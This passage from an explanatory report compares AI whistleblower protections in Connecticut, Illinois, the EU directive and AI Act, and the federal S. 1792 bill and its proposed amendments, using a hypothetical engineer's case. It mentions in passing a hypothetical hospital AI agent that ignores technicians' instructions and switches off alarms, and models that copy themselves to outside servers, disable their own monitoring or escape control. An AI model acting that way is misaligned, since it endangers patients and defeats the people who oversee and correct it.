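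By 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have an anonymous internal channel for warnings of catastrophic danger. They must give "reasonable" updates to the person who reported, whereas California requires monthly ones. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company may not share it with that person, while California only exempts the company from having to share it.

Davis Polk notes that Connecticut's frontier rules require no public disclosure. A developer that hides a dangerous test result therefore does not break them, so the rules create few new violations for employees to report.

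### Illinois: a ban on retaliation with few remedies

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follows California's definitions.

Illinois's SB 315 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and it forbids contracts that prevent these reports. Employees may report to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives companies' incident reports. California's law does not list its equivalent agency as a protected recipient. SB 315's anonymous reporting channel is nearly identical to California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)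 counts enhanced internal reporting among the Act's distinctive features.

SB 315's main weakness is enforcement. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the violations it punishes do not include retaliation or silencing contracts. It also gives employees no right to sue, so Ana would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place. That Act may help her more, because LawAI considers Illinois one of the states that protect some reports of danger even when no law has been broken.

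SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but employees make these reports under section 20. Another exemption might apply, but an employee worried about exposure could not be sure of that.

### What an annual audit can find

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

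The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, reported honestly on its models and sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

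Even an unreliable audit could change a company's decision to hide a danger. In the earlier example, hiding the fault was about $12 million cheaper than disclosing it. A separate 3.3% chance that an auditor would find the fault would make the two choices cost the same. A company that can repair a fault in four months might finish before the next audit, but its records could still show when managers first knew about it.

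The audit is a limited check on concealment. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. The state receives only a redacted report. The audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework, so it may not reveal that the framework is weak. It does not cover SB 315's separate rules on incident reports and whistleblowers.

An auditor who reads the files can discover that managers skipped a promised review, but may not discover a test result that nobody recorded unless Ana reports it. SB 315 does not include auditors among the people to whom she may safely report, so if she told the auditor about the result and then lost her job, she would have no clear protection under the Act.

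### The same engineer in four states

Suppose that in February 2027 Ana is an engineer at a large frontier developer, and her job makes her a covered employee. The company's hospital agent sometimes ignores technicians' instructions and switches off alarms. She estimates that one failure would probably kill 30 patients. The company has broken no law. Ana tells her manager, who does nothing, and then writes to the state attorney general. The table compares her position with that of an engineer who estimates 60 deaths.

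| Where she works | Protected if she expects 30 deaths? | Protected if she expects 60? | If the company dismisses her for a protected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Yes, under SB 53 | She can sue, and the company needs clear and convincing evidence |
| New York | Yes, under section 740 | Yes, under section 740 | She can sue within two years for her job and lost pay |
| Connecticut | Not under the AI law | Perhaps, if switching off alarms counts as a cyberattack | The attorney general can seek a small fine and a court order |
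| Illinois | Not under SB 315, but perhaps under the Whistleblower Act | Yes, under SB 315 | She cannot sue under SB 315, but perhaps can under the Whistleblower Act |

Connecticut's entry is uncertain because an AI agent switching off hospital alarms against instructions might count as a cyberattack. The state's law defines a cyberattack as exceeding authorised access to a system and impairing its data or availability.

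An employee and her company may disagree about which state's law applies. If Ana works from home in Connecticut for a team in New York, and her contract specifies California law, the company could argue for whichever law protects her least. Courts often give weight to where the employee does the work, but Ana would have to decide whether to report before any court had ruled.

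## The European Union's whistleblower directive and the AI Act

An engineer in Dublin or Paris has some rights that none of the four American states offers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum rules for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Each of the 27 member states must write them into national law and may add stronger protections. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

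### Who may report

SB 53 protects only covered employees when they warn of a danger. The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, unpaid trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects former employees who report what they learned in the job and applicants who report what they learned during recruitment.

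Protection extends to colleagues who help a whistleblower, and to workmates and relatives who might suffer for her report. SB 53 leaves relatives out.

The directive differs most from SB 53 in its protection of outside evaluators. Suppose Mei's testing firm and the developer it tests for are both in France. Mei may report a breach at the developer, because the directive covers breaches at organisations that a person deals with through work. The directive also protects a whistleblower's employer and lists early cancellation of a contract as a form of retaliation, so the developer may not cancel her firm's contract because of her report. Under SB 53, the developer could do so freely.

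Mei must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. She may report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. Anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties.

### Inside the company or straight to the authorities

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. Member states are supposed to encourage people to use this channel first, but a whistleblower may go straight to a national authority. The authority also has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. In New York, by contrast, a whistleblower must normally try to tell a supervisor first.

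Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as other whistleblowers.

### When going public is protected

The directive already protects public disclosure under certain conditions. SB 53 does not protect someone who tells a newspaper, and supporters of the federal AI whistleblower bill have proposed adding such protection.

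A whistleblower may publish if she has first reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within its deadline of three or six months. Telling only a manager is not enough. She may publish immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for example because the damage could be irreversible. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

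The 2024 open letter did not specify who decides that other processes have failed. The directive replaces that judgement with a deadline, but a company and its critic may still disagree about whether the authority's action was appropriate.

The right to publish can also make up for a weak authority. In the earlier model, hiding was the company's better choice if the agency ignored half of all reports. If every ignored insider then went to a journalist, hiding would no longer be the better choice. But the exposure would come three months late, and Ana's employer needed only four months to repair the agent.

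The immediate route suits urgent cases better. Suppose Ana finds the pathogen result in a developer's Paris office, six weeks before the model's release. If the release would breach the AI Act, she has a good argument that the danger is imminent and the damage irreversible. She could tell a newspaper that managers had removed the result from a safety summary. She could not safely publish the model's instructions, because the directive protects her only for disclosing information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. This limit addresses much of the worry that public whistleblowing would spread dangerous knowledge.

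Ana would still be taking a risk, because a court would decide later whether her grounds were reasonable, and countries differ on this part of the directive. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, national laws often allow going public only as a last resort.

### Contracts that demand silence

Article 24 forbids any agreement, policy or condition of employment that waives or limits employees' rights under the directive, including a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration.

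Under Article 21 of the directive, a person who makes a protected report does not violate an NDA or any other restriction on disclosure, provided she reasonably believed that the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Her employer cannot win a claim against her over that report for defamation, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets. She is also not liable for obtaining the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. California's section 1102.5, by contrast, has an exception for trade secrets.

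Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to. A silencing clause might count as an attempt even if the company never enforces it, which would make this rule similar to the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The directive does not settle this question, so the answer depends on national law.

OpenAI's old exit release would probably have conflicted with these rules, at least where it restricted reports of breaches. Excluding former employees from a tender offer might also count as retaliation, because the directive's definition includes omissions that cause them unjustified harm. But a non-disparagement clause could still stop them from criticising conduct that breaks no EU law.

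### Who has to prove what

Under American laws such as SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. Under the directive, she must show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action.

This helps most when the employer's motive is hidden. If Ana reports in March and loses her job in June, she does not need an email that connects the two. But an anonymous whistleblower must first prove that she wrote the report.

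The directive demands less of the employer than SB 53 does in one respect, because it does not require clear and convincing evidence. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed Ana anyway, she would win in California but might lose in a European country that applied an ordinary standard of proof.

### How the directive came to cover the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to Koivula and Koch, the directive protected a report about AI only if it fell into an area already listed, such as product safety or data protection.

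The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law didn't change Article 87 or the Act's general starting date, so the protection began on schedule. But it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, those used in sensitive areas or built into certain regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. If Ana's hospital agent turned out to be high-risk, she would be protected for reporting a breach of those duties, but only once they apply.

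The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models already apply. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. In the earlier model, if the employer's losses rose by $300 million, hiding would stop being profitable at about a 7% chance of exposure, down from 12.5%. Actual fines may be much smaller. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data protection company, expects corrective orders to outnumber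 major fines in the first year, though he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them. It opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025, eight months before Article 87 took effect. The Commission warned at the time that people who broke an NDA to use it had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

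The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the progress of their report and answer questions without giving their names. The office also promises internal procedures to protect identities, but if only a few people knew the information in a report, suspicion would still fall on them.

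The public can use a separate complaints tool, but it requires a name and contact details and does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. An employee who used it by mistake would give up her anonymity and might have her complaint rejected.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no count of reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have used the tool or what happened afterwards. Publishing the outcomes of reports would help insiders judge whether a new one is likely to lead to action.

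The office has the power to investigate. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can go on to evaluate a model itself. An insider could tell officials which test results to request, or report that her company left a test out of its answer.

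### Breaches of law, and dangers that are not breaches

The directive sets no minimum number of deaths for a report to be protected. If a failure in Ana's hospital agent would kill 30 patients, the directive would protect her report only if she reasonably believed that the failure involved a breach of EU law. New York's section 740 would protect her warning even if she did not believe that any law had been breached.

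The directive's definition of a breach narrows this gap a little, because it includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a covered EU law while complying with its wording. The AI Act's duty to reduce large-scale risks narrows it further, since a company that knows of a serious danger in a powerful model and does nothing has probably failed in that duty.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company's own use of an AI system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU. The Act may therefore not cover a model that a company uses only among its own staff in San Francisco, and Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reported on such a model. SB 53 does cover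 catastrophic risks from internal use. Legal experts already disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### Staff employed in California

The AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but the whistleblower directive does not protect all of that company's workers. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, so it covers someone based in the EU under a foreign contract, or someone based elsewhere under an EU contract. An engineer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract probably has no protection under the directive.

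She could still send an anonymous report to the AI Office, which might lead to an investigation. But if her employer identified her, California law would offer little help. The AI Act is not a federal, state or local law, so section 1102.5 would not cover her report, and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among its recipients. The federal trade secret immunity covers confidential reports to American officials but not European ones, so sending a secret test result to the AI Office could expose her to a lawsuit. She would be safer if the same conduct also broke a California law and she reported it to the state attorney general.

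The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) tells American insiders that they may qualify for SEC protection instead and advises them to find a lawyer before contacting the AI Office. Many of the people who know most about the leading models can therefore report to the EU but would not have its protection.

### How member states have applied the directive

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass laws implementing the directive. Only four met the deadline, and the EU's Court of Justice later fined six others for the delay (Nowers, *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, 2026). All 27 now have a law. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), none of these laws fully complies with the directive, and the Commission has taken countries to court for passing laws late but not yet for passing inadequate ones.

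Nowers summarises a study by the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group, and the Whistleblowing International Network, which scored each country's law against 20 standards of best practice. The average score was 14.2. Most countries scored well on whom they protect and on banning gag orders, but poorly on compensation and on court orders that help whistleblowers while their cases continue.

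They did worst at protecting people whose job is to report problems. This could matter a great deal in AI, because a safety tester who tells her manager about a dangerous result is doing her job. Under a law that leaves out such reports, Ana might have less protection than Luis, the website designer who came across the same file.

Weak compensation can be enough to change Ana's decision. As written, the directive resembles the column of the earlier table that combined protection with a contract ban, where she reported only because she could expect $100,000 in remedies. If she expected none, the cost of reporting would equal its value to her, and any further loss would keep her quiet.

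A Transparency International report, also summarised by Nowers, found that many national laws copy the directive's rule on the burden of proof without making sure that the burden moves to the employer in practice. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, and authorities rarely impose them. A third study, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals in six countries, and described internal channels that often exist only for show. In Luxembourg, however, 80% of respondents thought their report had been handled professionally. With so few people interviewed, that figure is weak evidence of how common good practice is, but it does suggest that the directive can work.

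The Commission is evaluating the directive and was due to report by the end of 2026. NEIWA (2026), a network of national whistleblowing and integrity authorities, has asked it to extend protection beyond the listed areas of EU law. Some campaigners are wary of reopening the directive, because the Commission is also trying to cut regulatory burdens on business and a revision could weaken protections for whistleblowers.

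## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act and its rivals

The EU protects an engineer in Dublin who reports a breach of the AI Act, but usually not her colleague in San Francisco, and American employees' rights vary by state. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give people who work with AI the same basic protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

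### What employees could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any security lapse that could let a person or a foreign entity acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Technology is emerging if it is at least comparable to the state of the art when the lapse occurs. The security engineer in the SB 53 example, who thought too many people could copy a model's weights, would qualify without having to link a theft to a catastrophe, but not if his company's model had already fallen well behind its rivals. The definition covers only acquisition by a person or a foreign entity, so it seems to leave out a model that copies itself to outside servers unaided.

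An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation related to developing, deploying or using AI. If Ana's employer advertises that its hospital agent never touched an alarm in testing, she could report deceptive advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and have federal protection from retaliation, which she lacks today. An AI violation can also be a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This second category requires no breach of law and no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a failure that would probably kill 30 patients, which is too small for SB 53.

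SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained very large models. The federal bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it defines AI broadly enough to include most software that learns from data. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and navigation apps. The bill would cover Ana's employer even if it had licensed its model from another company.

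### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Luis, the website designer who found the pathogen result in a shared folder, would have the same rights as the biologists who produced it. Mei, who works for an outside testing firm, would have only some of those rights. Her firm could not punish her for reporting the developer to the authorities. But the developer pays the firm, not Mei, so it is probably not her employer under the bill and could still end the firm's contract.

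Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They would not have to tell a supervisor first, whereas New York's section 740 normally requires it. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so it might not protect someone whose evidence is a trade secret. Suppose Ana sends a confidential test log to a senator to show a danger that breaks no law. The federal trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, so her employer might argue that sending the log was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect her. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the bill's text doesn't rule it out.

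### From complaint to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision after 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

Complaints to the department would follow the whistleblower law for airline workers, which uses the same two-step test as Sarbanes-Oxley. S. 1792 expressly applies this test to complaints but does not mention it for lawsuits. Courts would probably use it for both, since otherwise an employee's burden of proof could change halfway through her case, and adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

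The bill's time limits are easy to misread. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she learned the important facts, and never after ten years. The text does not say whether the six-year or the three-year limit prevails when they differ. The later date is the better reading, because the ten-year cap would otherwise have no purpose. The Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years, but an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the airline law allows 90 days for that. Congress gave Sarbanes-Oxley claimants their own limit of 180 days, and S. 1792 has no equivalent. If Ana waited five months, believing she had six years, she might lose the right both to complain to the Labor Department and to sue.

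If Ana won, she would be entitled to her old job with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. The $500,000 in pay she feared losing would become $1 million, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't double back pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting, so an employee who suffered no retaliation would receive nothing.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not require an employee to arbitrate before using them. OpenAI's old exit release, which required signers to give up whistleblower claims and arbitrate disputes, could not have waived a claim under the bill.

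### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

Congress first used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, to protect federal employees. According to the Senate committee's report on that law, a nuclear engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency official who complained in general terms that the agency was failing to protect the environment would not. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 kept the phrase.

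The leading case began in 2003, when Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court said that courts should judge such warnings by how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. A harm that could occur only in improbable conditions does not qualify, and a harm in the near future counts for more than a distant one. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

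Ana's warning fits this standard well. The alarms failed in 1.5% of trials, hospitals would use the agent every day, and patients could die. A colleague who warns that AI models may escape human control within ten years fears something much worse, but he would have to show why it is likely and how it would happen. His case would be stronger if he could cite a test in which a current model had disabled its own monitoring. The standard therefore suits dangers already observed in a particular system better than forecasts about AI in general, and many of the risks that worried the signatories of the 2024 open letter are forecasts.

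### The words "appropriately respond"

Federal employees need only report a danger to be protected. S. 1792 protects a report of a danger only if the company has failed to respond to it appropriately, or if the employee reasonably believes it has failed to. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July paper from AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to delete this condition. They want the bill to pass with or without amendments.

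They object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition and that the bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle what it means. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could answer a retaliation claim by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. If Ana's manager had opened a ticket for the alarm fault and scheduled a meeting for the next quarter, the company would say it had responded.

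The double burden is lighter than this suggests, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation. Ana would only have to prove that she had good reason to think the ticket was inadequate. Even that may be hard for a junior tester, who sees the danger but not the managers' discussions that follow.

The wording weakens protection most for an employee's first report. Suppose Ana finds the fault in the AI agent on Monday, tells her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday. When she spoke, the company had not yet had time to respond, so she had no failure to report. If she waited until the company had clearly failed to respond properly, she would be better protected, but the agent might already be running in hospitals.

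One argument for the condition is that companies manage known dangers all the time, and Congress may prefer to protect complaints about neglect rather than every reminder that a danger exists. Congress might also fear that employees will go to a regulator over reasonable decisions they dislike. Yet a company that is handling a danger well loses little if it cannot punish the person who raised it. Congress could keep the condition for reports to outside authorities and drop it for internal reports, whose purpose is to let the company respond.

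### Evaluators and breaches of state law

The July paper proposes protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also forbid retaliation by any entity that can influence that person's work through a contract. Mei's case is the reason for both changes. Researchers at evaluation organisations often work with a developer through an unpaid partnership, so they are neither its employees nor its contractors. They may still see that the developer has reported its test results selectively.

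Congress has widened whistleblower laws in this way before. It extended protection to the staff of federal contractors, and in 2010 it amended Sarbanes-Oxley to cover subsidiaries after officials had dismissed many cases because the employee worked for one. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The proposed wording goes further, because it would also protect a hospital that tried an early version of Ana's agent under a written agreement. If the developer then ended the trial for commercial reasons, it might have to defend the decision in court. Limiting the amendment to people engaged to test or audit a system would avoid this.

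Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state laws on AI. As the bill stands, an employee who reported that a developer had broken its published safety framework, which SB 53 forbids, would have no federal claim unless the breach also involved a danger or a violation of federal law. They also want the bill to protect reports to state regulators and attorneys general. It already lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying a federal one, so a state attorney general may qualify, but an employee could not be sure of that.

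### Equity, and the clauses that threaten it

Much of an AI researcher's wealth may be in shares, which the law on lost pay was not written to cover. The July paper cites self-reported figures showing that Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, with between 44% and 57% of it in equity. S. 1792 promises double "back pay" but doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think an employee could probably recover lost vested equity under the bill, and perhaps unvested equity as well. However, courts have treated such losses as speculative, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues propose that the doubled sum expressly include equity.

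They also propose a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The bill stops employers from relying on a contract against someone who has made a protected report, but it does not forbid contracts that scare employees out of reporting. The amendment would outlaw imposing, keeping or threatening to enforce any agreement that an employee could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports.

Ana's earlier figures show how much these changes could matter. She would give up $250,000 to have the hospitals told, and she has a 40% chance of losing $500,000 in pay once the law protects her and a 25% chance of losing $1.2 million in equity.

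| | Equity not recoverable | Recoverable at its value | Recoverable at double | Threatening clause banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lost pay | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected lost equity | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Legal cost | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected remedies for pay | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected remedies for equity | 0 | 150 | 300 | 0 |
| Net cost with an even chance of winning | 350 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
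| Net cost with a one in four chance | 450 | 375 | 300 | 150 |

If she has an even chance of winning any claim, she reports if courts would let her recover her equity and stays silent if they would not. If her chance is one in four, which is more realistic given the Sarbanes-Oxley record, even double recovery is not enough, and she reports only if the ban has removed the clause. Remedies help her only if a lawsuit goes well, whereas deleting the clause removes the threat before anyone sues. The ban would not stop a company from hurting her in other ways, such as by leaving her out of a share sale.

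### Penalties, visas and going public

S. 1792 would make a company compensate the employee but would not fine the company. The July paper would let the Labor Department fine individuals up to $10,000 per violation and organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times SB 53's penalty for retaliation. Managers who deliberately retaliate could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The paper predicts that prosecutions would be rare and relies on the threat of them to deter retaliation. Large penalties could make employers less willing to admit fault in a settlement, and most employees who get anything through OSHA, the agency that handles such complaints, get it by settling.

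Under other proposals, any punishment within 90 days of a report would count as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, as under California law. An official who found reasonable cause to suspect retaliation could ask a court for an early order, as California's Labor Commissioner can. The power to seek a court order would add less than the July paper implies, because the airline law that S. 1792 borrows already lets the Labor Department order an employer to reinstate a worker while the employer contests the finding. Both kinds of order depend on an official finding reasonable cause, which OSHA seldom does.

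Foreign employees on H-1B visas, which tie skilled workers to a sponsoring employer, may have to leave the country if they are dismissed. The July paper would treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. She could qualify before a ruling on her complaint by making a credible case with documents. An immigration official would therefore have to decide early whether a claim was plausible, and some weak claims would get through. Waiting for a ruling, however, would mean that help came after the worker had left.

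The most contentious proposal would protect employees who go public if reporting has brought no adequate action within a reasonable period, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. It would not cover classified information. The conditions resemble those in the EU directive, but the directive gives authorities a fixed deadline of three or six months, while under this proposal employees would have to judge for themselves what counts as "a reasonable period."

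Gitau and colleagues call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, but federal employees already have some protection for it. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. Congress could reasonably treat private companies differently, since they have trade secrets that competitors would pay for. It could also protect public warnings of a danger without protecting publication of the technical evidence, which would address most of the concern about trade secrets.

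### The case against the bill

Opponents have said little about S. 1792 in public. Its weakest point is probably its breadth. A small firm that forecasts sales with machine learning would be as exposed to claims as a company building the most capable models, and every employer would have to consider the risk of owing double back pay before dismissing someone who had complained about software. Supporters would reply that a protected report must still concern a breach of federal law, a security lapse in state-of-the-art technology, or a substantial and specific danger, and that few complaints about a sales forecast would qualify.

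The business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 argued that researchers disagree about what is risky and that employers need a clear rule. That objection is stronger against S. 1792, because its danger standard has no minimum number of deaths and the bill does not define its condition about appropriate responses. Deleting that condition would remove some uncertainty but widen the protection, so it is unlikely to satisfy companies that want both clarity and narrow coverage.

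Companies could also object to who can receive reports. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records law and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. S. 1792 protects a report to any of the 535 members of Congress but has no similar rule for how they must handle it. A confidentiality duty for recipients would not weaken whistleblowers' protections.

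Some politicians resist AI legislation as a whole. In September 2026 President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A whistleblower bill sets no rules for building models, so a president who opposes regulation might still accept it.

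### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The U.S. Senate (2025) sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. Twenty-two groups wrote to the health and labor committee's Republican chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

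In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The Legal 500 reports the failed attempt without naming an objector or giving a reason, and the bill was still pending in November. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking many bills this way in the last week before the election recess. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from being fast-tracked that month, so a Republican objection to Grassley's bill is plausible but not established. Senators can also object over procedure or because they want a hearing first, so the failure is weak evidence of how many oppose the bill.

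Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members often attach stalled proposals to it. S.Amdt. 6115, an AI whistleblower amendment to the defence bill, dates from June 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the final bill for fiscal 2027 as of 1 December, and that the push to add AI provisions centred on chip sales to China. It was therefore undecided whether the final bill would protect AI whistleblowers.

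If Congress does not pass S. 1792 before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Grassley will be in the minority, but three of the bill's original sponsors will be in the majority.

### Federal preemption

Rival federal proposals could affect whistleblowers mainly through preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to review and challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that an executive order cannot block states. Congress can override state laws, and several proposals before it would do so.

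S. 1792 contains no clause that overrides state law, so Ana could use it alongside SB 53 or New York's section 740. A coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress in December 2025 to support the bill and oppose preemption. The two positions are connected because a federal law that removed the duties states impose on AI companies would also leave employees with fewer breaches to report.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that this ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois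 would be "federalized". Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he evidently does not see it as an alternative to his own proposal.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

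Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes its contents from a confidential copy that Politico obtained. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and close at hand. It would have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and cause either $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would override some state AI laws, including SB 53.

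That draft would require outside evaluators like Mei to report, which S. 1792 does not do. But a developer could still choose a more agreeable evaluator next time, and the fault that could kill 30 patients would again fall below the threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company would update the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

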